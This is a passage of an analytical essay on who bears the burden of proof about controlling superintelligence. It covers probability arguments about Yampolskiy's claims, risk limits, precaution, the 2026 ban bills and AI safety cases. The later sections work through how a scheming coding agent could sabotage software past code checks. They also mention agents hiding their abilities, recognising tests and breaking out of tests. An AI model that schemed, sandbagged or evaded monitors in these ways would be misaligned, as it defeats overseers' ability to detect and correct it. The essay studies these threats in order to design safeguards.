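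Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 50% and $d$ is 10%. The result is $0.45 / 0.95$, or about 47%, so the missing proof lowers the probability of control by less than three percentage points.

With a higher $d$, the same silence weighs far more:

| Chance that a proof would exist by now if control were achievable | Probability of control after finding no proof (starting from 50%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
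| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

So Yampolskiy needs a high $d$. It would be high if many able people had spent decades looking for a proof, agreed on exactly what to prove, and already found proofs for easier systems of the same kind. Yampolskiy reports that he found no academic publication devoted to whether the control problem is solvable, and he thought his own paper was the first. If he was right, hardly anybody had looked for a proof. More people have worked on guarantees since 2020, so the absence of a proof should now count a little more against control, but they still can't write down what "harm" means in a form a computer could check.

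He creates a worse difficulty for himself by saying, in the same paper, that even if people could build a safe system, they could not prove it was safe. He also says that the proof he wants from the optimists should ideally be constructive, meaning that it should produce a method of control and not merely show that one exists. If he is right that a safe system can't be proved safe, such a proof would be missing whether or not control is possible, so $d$ is zero and the 50% stays at 50%.

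He might settle for a weaker proof, that some possible design is safe, and the lack of one could still count somewhat against control. Or he might say that nobody should build anything that can't be proved safe. That is a coherent rule for making decisions, but it gives no reason to think that the thing is unsafe.

The silence on the other side counts too. Suppose that, if adequate control were impossible, there would also be a 10% chance that somebody would have proved it by now. None of the impossibility proofs examined so far rules out adequate control, so this proof is missing as well, and

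$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 50\%.$$

The two missing proofs cancel out. With other numbers they wouldn't cancel exactly, but anyone who counts one of them should count the other.

### Impossible, or just unsolved?

Yudkowsky objects to quick declarations of impossibility in a passage that Yampolskiy reprints. He argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. People once called flying machines impossible too. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof from the feeling "I can't see any way to do that", and admits that whenever he had called something impossible himself, he had meant the feeling.

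He is right about what an impossibility claim has to cover, but in the same passage he says it is more likely that the problem is solvable and nobody will get around to solving it in time. In another remark that Yampolskiy quotes, he says he would feel very relaxed about people's chances if they had 200 years and could fail without penalty. "Solvable" can mean solvable eventually or solvable before somebody builds a superintelligence. If people have only a few years, they need the problem to be solvable in the second sense, and slow progress is much better evidence against that than a missing proof.

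The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that slow progress is strong evidence either. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that cleanly stated algorithmic problems are usually solved or proved impossible within ten years, and that early failures are weak evidence that a problem is difficult. If the clean versions of the control problem turned out to be impossible, Christiano would expect a messier problem that takes more concerted effort but consists mostly of fairly easy tasks.

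His ten-year rule has famous exceptions. Computer scientists posed the question of whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve) in 1971, and it is still open. His point about early failures also weakens with time. Suppose a solvable problem has a 7% chance of being solved in any given year, and the probability that the problem is solvable starts at 50%. One year of failure lowers that probability to 48%, ten years to 33%, and thirty years to 10%. Yampolskiy quoted Christiano in 2020, so the failures are now a little less early. But this calculation assumes steady work on a well-defined problem, and for most of that time only a few researchers were working on one that they couldn't define.

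Christiano adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help people agree not to build dangerous systems, and Yampolskiy does not dispute this.

### Stating a starting point instead

Some people would rather not talk about burdens of proof. They see placing the burden on the other side as a way of ending the conversation, since the side without the burden then has nothing to do. They want each side to state its prior (the probability it starts from) and give reasons for it.

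The priors are far apart. Yampolskiy quotes Tobias Baumann, who puts the chance that advanced AI will be aligned with its operators' goals at about 80%, after allowing for the views of people more pessimistic than he is. Another writer in the same collection gives humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem within 20 years. The two are answering slightly different questions, but with $d$ at 10%, the formula lowers the 80% only to 78% and the 1% to 0.9%. The missing proof therefore hardly affects their disagreement, which comes almost entirely from their priors.

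Their reasons are therefore more interesting than who has the burden of proof. Baumann argues that designers are free to choose an AI's structure and goals, that only one approach has to work, and that nobody is actively trying to prevent a solution. The first claim looks doubtful for systems whose developers choose a training target but can't choose, or even read, what the network learns from it. Yampolskiy starts by observing that there seems to be no evidence of a less intelligent agent keeping control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. He considers babies as a possible counterexample, since they get much more capable adults to look after them, but says the babies don't control those adults.

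Baumann relies on designers' freedom and Yampolskiy on the lack of precedents. Each has picked a comparison that suits his conclusion, and stating priors can't determine which comparison is right. It also lets people choose any number they like and call the discussion a draw, whereas arguing about the burden of proof at least requires somebody to produce some evidence. Still, readers who know what each man relies on know what to check.

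Yampolskiy replies that researchers who think AI will be controllable are presenting opinions, while multiple impossibility results support his own conclusion. A theorem outweighs an opinion if both address the same question. But his theorems are about full control, or about procedures that must work for every possible program, while Baumann is estimating how likely engineers are to find one approach that works. Yampolskiy also admits that the pessimists he surveyed offered no more proof or rigour than the optimists.

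He ends his 2020 paper with advice from the computer scientist Richard Lipton that seems to count against his own argument. Lipton says that when a proof shows that no method of a certain type can solve a problem, researchers should look harder at methods of other types. Lipton is troubled that such proofs often rely on anecdote or personal experience to persuade people that the type includes every method worth trying. Methods of other types include a checker that wrongly rejects some harmless programs and a safeguard that fails once in a million years.

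### Should the pessimists have to prove catastrophe?

Sceptics about AI catastrophe make the opposite demand. In 2026 the magazine Persuasion published a reply to Andrea Miotti, who had called in its pages for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. According to the reply, the case for catastrophe rests on the claims that people can measure intelligence and compare it between humans and machines, that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop goals of their own. The reply calls each claim mostly or entirely false, and suggests that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it.

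It is fair to ask for evidence, and anyone who puts the odds of extinction above 99%, as Yampolskiy does, has at least as heavy a burden of proof as any optimist. But refuting an argument for catastrophe, or Yampolskiy's proofs, doesn't show that people can control a superintelligence.

The reply also makes confident claims that need support. It says that anyone can inspect a chatbot's internal deliberations by clicking on the "thinking" indicator. But experiments have repeatedly found that the visible reasoning leaves out things that influenced the answer. The reply also says that virtually all real processes of improvement eventually stop. This is probably true, but AI improvement could stop far above human ability.

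Some sceptics go further and want conclusive proof of the danger before anyone acts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this demand with the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when the scientific consensus was weaker than it is now. Small island states answered the same demand by saying "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

No superintelligence exists yet, so people would see no catastrophe from one whether or not it could be controlled. The fact that no AI has wiped out humanity so far is therefore no evidence against the pessimists. Using it against them is an argument from ignorance with the same defect as Yampolskiy's.

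Smaller failures are still evidence about control. If AI agents had followed their instructions more reliably as they became more capable, and had never broken out of a test, pessimists should have become less worried. The break-ins of 2026 instead support the pessimists' view, but they are only modest evidence about superintelligence, because badly configured tests and weak containment partly explain them.

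A 2026 exchange between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander shows how much can depend on what people treat as the default. Pinker wrote an open letter listing reasons AI might not be so dangerous. One was that warnings about superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

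Alexander replies that the "default hypothesis" should be that each generation of models will be better than the last. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will level off just below human ability. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. He answers the objection that intelligence has many dimensions by saying that size does too, and a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

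Godden and Walton (2007), in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, describe a presumption as a status of a claim that shifts the burden of proof in a dialogue. Alexander's default is such a presumption, because Pinker now has to explain why the trend should stop. Alexander supports it by citing several years of improvement, and a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on benchmarks as different as grammar and programming. The study is good evidence that models which improve at one thing tend to improve at others.

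His default is about capability, though. It makes superintelligence harder to dismiss as a confused idea, and so the control problem harder to ignore. A reader could accept it and still put the chance of controlling such a system at 80% or at 1%.

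## Should developers have to show control before they build or release a system?

Those two estimates are far apart, but they may lead to the same decision. Someone who puts the chance of control at 80% still sees a 20% chance of losing it, and most people would refuse that risk if it meant that everyone might die. Anyone making a rule for such decisions first has to settle how small the chance of failure must be and who has to prove it.

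### How much risk is too much?

Suppose that a superintelligence would bring a benefit $B$ if people kept control of it and a loss $L$ if they didn't, both compared with not building it. If $p$ is the chance that they lose control, building it is worth, on average,

$$(1-p)B - pL,$$

which is positive only if

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If the loss is only as large as the benefit, the highest acceptable chance of losing control is 50%, so people should build whenever control is more likely than not. If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the limit falls to 0.1%. Developers who are 99% sure of control should then hold off, even if their opponents can't show that control will probably fail. The burden of proof falls on the developers because the possible loss is so much larger than the benefit, and this argument doesn't depend on any of Yampolskiy's theorems.

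The figure of 999 is only an illustration, and the real one depends on what people count. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If a superintelligence cured it 30 years sooner than people would have managed alone, it would save about 300 million lives. Losing control might cost the lives of all eight billion or so people alive today, so the limit would be

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 8} \approx 3.6\%.$$

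Someone who thinks a superintelligence would also end ageing could set the limit many times higher, perhaps even at a 20% risk, while someone who counts the generations who would never be born could set it close to zero.

A company that does this calculation for itself gets a different answer, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the most it can lose is ten times what it hopes to gain, its limit is 1/11, or about 9%. At any risk between 0.1% and 9%, the company would gain on average by building, but everybody else would have reason to stop it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, calls AI risk an economic externality for this reason, meaning a cost that a business leaves other people to bear. He adds that when the risks are so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves they will find a good enough solution.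 So a company should have to convince somebody who doesn't share its profits that the risk is low enough.

### Waiting, and the risks of not building

The sum so far treats the choice as now or never, but developers can usually wait. Suppose that a delay costs $D$ in lost benefits and lowers the chance of failure from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Building now is worth $B - p_0(B+L)$, and building later is worth $B - D - p_1(B+L)$, so waiting is better if

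$$p_0 - p_1 > \frac{D}{B+L}.$$

If the loss is 999 times the benefit and a year's delay reduces the benefit by 5%, the risk has to fall by only 0.005 percentage points to make the delay worthwhile. A system with a 0.05% chance of failure is within the 0.1% limit, but its developers should still wait if another year's work would bring the risk down to 0.04%.

Developers who wait may also learn that a system they should not build now is safe enough to build. Suppose a design has a 10% chance of having a certain flaw, and a flawed design has a 2% chance of failing. The average risk is 0.2%, so nobody should build the system without knowing whether it has the flaw. If a year of study would reveal that, there is a 90% chance that the developers could then go ahead and get nearly all the benefit.

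A delay achieves nothing unless someone uses it to make the system safer or learn more about it. Yampolskiy doesn't expect research to ever bring $p$ down far enough, so for him a pause is useful only while it lasts.

Delay also harms people. When a member of Congress called for a pause in November 2026, someone who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Bengio answers such appeals by saying that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later, but that doesn't help a man who will die before then. Still, by the count of lives above, a year's delay leads to ten million deaths but saves more lives than that on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by over 0.12 percentage points. The cure might also come from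 a weaker system, which a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow.

Not building may be dangerous too, since a superintelligence might have prevented some other disaster. If $R$ is the expected loss from not building, the limit rises to

$$\frac{B+R}{B+L}.$$

Natural disasters make little difference to the limit. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, so by the rule of three its natural risk of extinction is unlikely to exceed 0.1% per century, although this estimate may be biased because only a species that survived could make it. Even if a superintelligence removed this risk for a century, the limit would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

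Human rivals can make a large difference. Suppose a developer is sure that if she doesn't build a superintelligence, a careless competitor will, with a 5% chance of disaster. Even if she ignores any benefit from the competitor's system, her limit rises to

$$\frac{1 + 0.05 \times 999}{1000} \approx 5.1\%.$$

This reasoning works only if building first stops the competitor. If it doesn't, the world faces both risks. The competitor can also reason the same way about her, and then each may take a risk that neither would have taken alone. A law that binds both companies could solve this problem, but a promise by one of them doesn't.

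### Who has to find the danger?

In 2023, outside teams were starting to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and some people in the field thought a company should be free to release any model if the testers found nothing wrong with it. Under that rule the testers bear the burden of proof, and a dangerous model passes if they run out of time before finding the danger.

Critics wanted to reverse the burden of proof, partly because tests can miss a danger, as the rule of three and the sandbagging games suggest. They also pointed out that developers have more money, more staff and better access to the model than any outside team. It makes sense to ask for evidence from the side that can most easily get it. The critics proposed that a company supply evidence that its model is safe, and that a government body, or one the government approves, review that evidence.

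One objection is that nobody knows what evidence would be enough to show control, so the duty would in effect be a ban. Even people who supported the duty in 2023 admitted they had no concrete answer.

For superintelligence, the objection that the rule amounts to a ban is correct, but that doesn't refute the rule. If nobody can tell whether the chance of failure is 0.01% or 50%, developers shouldn't build the system yet. Unlike an ordinary ban, this one ends as soon as someone finds a way to show control, which gives companies a reason to fund that research. For weaker systems, the objection depends mostly on the demand for "proof", and a hospital needs only good evidence that control is adequate.

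### Precaution

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a mild and a strict version. Governments adopted the mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threatened serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, agreed on the strict version, which says that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

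Bengio's position is somewhere between them. He argues that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI smarter than people would behave as its developers intend, and that many people who tell him not to worry offer intuitions rather than arguments. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks that if all countries and companies could act as one, they could simply avoid experiments with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI. He also opposes waiting until such systems exist before regulating them, because laws and treaties can take decades to put in place.

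The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that the strict principle forbids every option, including inaction. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, whose smoke kills people. Similarly, building a superintelligence might kill everyone, and not building one might deprive millions of people of a cure, so the strict principle would forbid both.

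Sunstein is right about the strict version of the precautionary principle. Calling extinction an infinite loss doesn't help, because then no activity would be allowed any risk of extinction, not even virus research meant to prevent a pandemic. But he would narrow the principle rather than abandon it, and he defends special precautions against harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. This narrower principle does favour waiting, because humanity might never recover from losing control of AI. A cure that arrives ten years late is a terrible loss to those who die in the meantime, but humanity still gets the cure.

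Bengio writes that scientific decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. The theory leads to the limit $B/(B+L)$, which is very cautious when $L$ is large but still requires people to count what they give up.

### The comparison with medicines

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to treat advanced AI roughly as they treat medicines. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* (Bhatti, 2025) summarises his debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy. Before selling a new drug, Tegmark said, a company has to run trials, measure the side effects and convince independent experts that the benefits outweigh them. An AI company would likewise have to show, for example, that its system won't escape human control or teach terrorists to make biological weapons.

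Thalidomide shows the advantage of this arrangement. In 1960 a company applied for permission to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. She was still asking a year later, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects. Kelsey hadn't known about the birth defects when she first turned the company down. If she had needed to prove that the drug was dangerous, it would probably have gone on sale. A rule that protects against dangers nobody has thought of is especially valuable for AI.

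One historical objection is that governments regulate most technologies only after seeing the harm they cause. American law didn't require evidence of a drug's safety until 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. Tegmark concedes the pattern, noting that people had fire before fire codes and cars before seat belts. He replies that people could learn from those mistakes because humanity survived them, but that it might not survive losing control of a superintelligence.

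Ball thinks AI is more like earlier technologies than Tegmark does. People have used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers without losing control of either. Tegmark answers that people took part in every step of those improvements, but a machine better than people at AI research could improve itself without them. So history supports waiting for harm before regulating only where people would survive the harm. Even in those cases, regulators no longer have to wait for the first example, because AI agents broke into several organisations in 2026.

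Ball's point about general-purpose technology is harder to answer. A drug is one product with a limited set of uses, but the same language model might summarise contracts for a bank and read X-rays for a hospital. Ball observes that governments don't license computers in general, but set standards for banking systems and medical devices. This is a good argument for checking most risks use by use. But a model that can help someone design a virus has that ability wherever it is used, so somebody has to check the model itself. Ball accepts regulation of dangerous abilities that people can test for, which puts him fairly close to Tegmark.

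He also expects interest groups to misuse safety rules. A union might call a system unsafe because it threatens jobs, and an established company might do the same to protect its business. At worst, a few officials and approved laboratories would control the technology. A law could reduce this danger by naming the harms that count, such as mass death and loss of control, and excluding competition and unemployment. Some danger would remain, because large companies can pay for years of trials more easily than small ones. Tegmark is more hopeful and expects companies to compete to meet the standard first, as he thinks drug companies do.

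Ball would rather rely on lawsuits, voluntary standards and experience. Lawsuits work for ordinary harms because a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to prevent them. But they are poorly suited to a catastrophe that would cost more than the company owns, or to an extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Tegmark also cites nuclear power, where he says companies must show that a catastrophic meltdown would happen less than once every 10,000 years on average. That standard would be too lax for a superintelligence because it allows a risk of about 1% over a century, ten times the 0.1% limit.

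Reactor engineers can at least estimate such numbers, because they know how pumps and valves fail and how often. Tegmark puts the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe above 90% if nobody slows development down. He relies partly on his own research into having AI systems help people oversee stronger ones, a method he says fails 92% of the time even in optimistic scenarios. But that research modelled oversight as a series of games between weaker and stronger AI systems, so while it can show that the method is unpromising, it can't supply a failure rate for a system that nobody has built.

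The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify restrictions. They consider the estimates little more than guesses, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

They are right that the numbers are unreliable, and Tegmark's 90% deserves no more trust than anyone else's. But a government that permits a superintelligence is relying on an equally unreliable estimate that the risk is small. Uncertainty doesn't make the risk smaller either. If one adviser puts the risk at 0.001% and another puts it at 1%, someone who gives them equal weight should act on the average, about 0.5%. That is five times the limit of 0.1%, even though one adviser's estimate is a hundred times smaller than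 the limit.

If estimates are averaged, anyone could block any technology by announcing a very high estimate of its risk. An estimate should count only if there is a reason behind it, such as a plausible account of how the harm would happen or examples of smaller failures of the same kind. Fears about superintelligence have some support of both kinds, unlike fears about many other technologies, which have had neither.

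Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the two kinds of error aren't equal, because in a free country the government has to justify its restrictions. This is a reasonable presumption for activities whose risks fall mainly on the people who choose them. Regulators sometimes let dying patients risk their own lives on unproven drugs, but a company that builds a superintelligence would be risking everyone's life.

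### One system, or all of them?

When Yampolskiy demands that somebody show control, he could mean control of superintelligence in general, or a particular company's control of a particular system in a particular use. Drug regulators ask whether one drug is safe enough for one group of patients, not whether medicines in general are safe, so good results for aspirin wouldn't have helped the company that wanted to sell thalidomide.

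The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The British peer Philip Hunt describes these conditions in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The signatories include Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to the campaigner Andrea Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

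A consensus is easier to reach than a proof. Most experts, for example, trust encryption without a proof that it's secure. But a consensus would require researchers whose estimates of the chance of control now differ by a factor of 80 to agree much more closely. The Statement presumably includes public support, which isn't evidence of control, because people are entitled to refuse a risk to their own lives, even one that scientists consider small. Tegmark cites a poll in which 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, though some of them may want a slower approach rather than a ban.

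Meeting the general demand doesn't meet the demand about particular systems, or vice versa. Engineers know how to build safe bridges, but inspectors still check each one. A hospital can have good evidence that its model reads X-rays safely even if nobody ever learns to control a superintelligence. Applying the general demand to every AI system would force the hospital to give up a useful program because of what a very different system might do. But if a superintelligence had to meet only the demand about particular systems, a company could say that it had to build one to test it.

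AI systems can do harm before they are released, which weakens the comparison with medicines. A new drug is harmless until somebody takes it, so regulators can wait until the company wants to try it on people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time, so a rule that required approval only before release wouldn't have stopped them. Tegmark considers AI that improves AI the digital equivalent of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. That comparison suits the development stage better, because the biologists need approval before they start and must work in a suitably secure laboratory.

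If developers must show control before they build a system, there is no system to test. A company could instead offer forecasts based on smaller models, a containment plan and a list of results that would make it stop. Drug regulators face the same difficulty and proceed in stages, from animals to a few volunteers and then to thousands of patients. AI regulators could similarly allow slightly more capable systems, or slightly wider permissions, one step at a time. This works as long as a failure at each stage is small enough to learn from, but nobody knows at which stage failures would become too large for that.

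### The bills of autumn 2026

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to submit plans to it before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

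Until the department had its staff and rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, this generally means a system trained with at least $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, a threshold the department could adjust each year. Training on that scale costs millions of dollars, so most small companies could keep developing their systems, unless they fine-tune other companies' large models. Without an exception for repairs, though, the pause would also stop developers from using training to fix a fault they had just found.

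The bill would ban superintelligence itself permanently, so no evidence of control would make it legal. This is stricter than the Statement, which sets conditions for ending the ban. The bill's ban would also move part of the burden of proof back to the government. A company that wants approval must show that its system is acceptable, but to imprison someone for building a superintelligence, for up to 20 years, prosecutors would have to prove that the person built one.

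Whether they could would depend on how a ban defined the systems it covered, and Ball thinks bans fail because of this problem. He imagines a future model that solves old problems in mathematics, writes better code than any engineer and greatly speeds up science, but poses no threat to human control. He argues that a definition broad enough to include this model would ban something wonderful, while a narrow one would ban almost nothing.

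The sponsors' wording shows how hard this is. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which could arguably have included chatbots already on sale. The bill they introduced instead covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans. Many chatbots can already do that when told to, so regulators would have to decide how capable of deception a system must be before the ban applies.

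A British bill's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the human authorities. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, drafted the bill, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The definition avoids comparing machines with people, and it would leave Ball's brilliant but harmless mathematician legal if someone could show that it was harmless. But regulators would have to know whether a system could do such damage before it had ever tried.

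Neither country can bind the other, or China. Ball argues that if Western countries give up superintelligence and China doesn't, they will give China the lead. Tegmark replies that the Chinese Communist Party wouldn't allow a technology it couldn't control. He says Elon Musk once told Chinese officials that a superintelligence would end up running China instead of them, and that China issued its first comprehensive AI rules within months. This account is second-hand and doesn't show that the warning led to the rules, but the Chinese government does have an incentive to prevent such a technology, because it would gain nothing from a superintelligence that took over from it.

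But that incentive won't stop rivals who think they can control what they build. Miotti accepts that a national ban isn't enough and wants the United States and its allies to seek agreements with other countries and deter any that refuse. The American bill would also make an international ban official policy. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections. Such an agreement would matter at least as much as the ban itself, because neither government is likely to stop on the other's word.

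Both bills face strong opposition. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it wouldn't get much further, because bills from individual members rarely become law.

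In Washington, even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the bill's sponsors, wanted "a more measured approach". In November the House and Senate versions were both still in committee. The Democrats won both chambers that month, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the bill, wants them to make a pause and a ban their first priority. But bills that haven't passed lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. They would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

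## What would count as showing control, and who requires it today?

If bills like these passed, officials would have to decide what evidence to accept from a company that says it can control its system. Engineers in other dangerous industries usually set out such evidence in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the UK AI Security Institute made them part of its research in 2024 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

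### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three kinds of part, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define roughly like this:

- A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "this agent cannot send files outside the company".
- *Evidence* consists of facts that support the claim, such as test results.
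- An *argument* explains why somebody who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim.

The company should state the argument linking its evidence to its claim, even if the argument seems obvious. Suppose testers ask an agent 50 times to send a file outside the company, and it fails every time. This supports the claim only if the agent was really trying, had the tools it will have at work, and faced the same network settings. A doubt that would undermine the claim if justified is called a *defeater*. The company has to answer each defeater, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it accepts that risk.

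A company can argue that its model can't cause a given harm, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that the model wouldn't try. The third, an alignment argument, depends most on explaining the model, because a model that hides its aims can behave just like one that doesn't. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, expect that developers will soon be unable to argue that the most capable models can't cause harm. They also don't know of any alignment argument that a developer's customers could rely on. That leaves safeguards, so a safety case for a frontier model now has to be mostly about control.

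### A safety case for a coding agent

Barrett and colleagues worked through an example about an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The company has to show that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of over $10 million.

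They allow half of this risk for harm that involves human malice. They then divide the other half equally between honest mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim of its own. The limit for scheming is therefore

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{40{,}000}.$$

A scheming agent could sabotage the robots' software or attack the company's own computers. Barrett and colleagues haven't settled how to divide the last figure between these routes, so suppose each gets half, or 1 in 80,000.

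RobotCorp cautiously assumes that the agent is misaligned. The company relies on checks that inspect every software change, and on physical limits that stop a robot from moving dangerously whatever commands its software sends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checks miss one sabotaged change in 100 and the physical limits fail to prevent the resulting harm one time in 1,000. A single sabotage attempt then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, which is within the risk limit, but two attempts have about a 1 in 50,000 chance, which exceeds it.

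RobotCorp also plans to suspend the agent once anyone confirms that it is scheming. With prompt suspension, the agent gets a second attempt only if the checks missed the first, a third only if they missed both, and so on. The total risk is

$$0.001 \times (0.01 + 0.01^2 + 0.01^3 + \dots) \approx \frac{1}{99{,}000},$$

so it stays within the limit however often the agent is willing to try.

But this assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance of getting past the checks. Suppose instead that there are 100 equally likely kinds of sabotage, and the checks always catch 99 of them and never catch the last. If the agent happens to choose the one they miss, it can repeat it. With 100 attempts, the chance of harm is

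$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.999^{100}) \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050},$$

about 76 times the limit. A team that planted sabotage of every kind to test the checks would measure 99% detection in both cases. An explanation of why the checks miss what they miss would distinguish the two.

The table shows where else an explanation would help.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Would explaining the model help? |
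|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's physical limits hold whatever its software does | Engineering tests | The agent can change the limits' settings | No |
| Nobody can add code without a check | Attempts to get around the checks | The agent helped to write the checking software | Very little |
| The checks catch 99% of sabotage | Planted sabotage | The agent thinks of a kind that nobody planted | Yes, if it reveals how the agent would hide sabotage |
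| The agent did its best when testers asked it to write sabotage | Its results on other coding tasks | It was hiding its abilities | Yes |
| An updated model is as safe as the old one | Repeated tests | The new model recognises the tests | Yes |

Lee and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence a safety case can use, including evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. For RobotCorp, evidence of this kind would mainly support the claims about what the agent might do outside the tests. The physical limits don't depend on it, which is a good reason for RobotCorp to rely on those limits as much as it can.

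Barrett and colleagues couldn't justify using the agent yet, because nobody had built or tested most of the safeguards. They therefore changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay to build and test them. They also complain that AI developers don't supply a safety case for the model itself, as makers of railway and car components do for their parts. RobotCorp has to write the safety case for its robots, even though it can't find out how a model fails as easily as Google can.

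### What reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but RobotCorp couldn't simply reuse it, because it relies on the oversight inside Google. Six people, led by Barrett, spent about a day a week on it for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what they found. DeepMind's argument runs like this:

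1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how people oversee it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

If $H$ is severe harm, $S$ is stealth and $A$ is awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \therefore\ \neg H.$$

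The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. It also doesn't require DeepMind to show what goals the model has, which would be harder.

The reviewers doubted the first premise. DeepMind supported it by comparing the model to an employee, arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. The reviewers replied with two incidents that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012.

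The reviewers defined severe harm as a loss of over $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike meets that standard, but Knight Capital is a weak example. Although both incidents were accidents and DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage, they show how much damage one accepted change can do. A saboteur may not need exceptional stealth if the change looks like an honest mistake.

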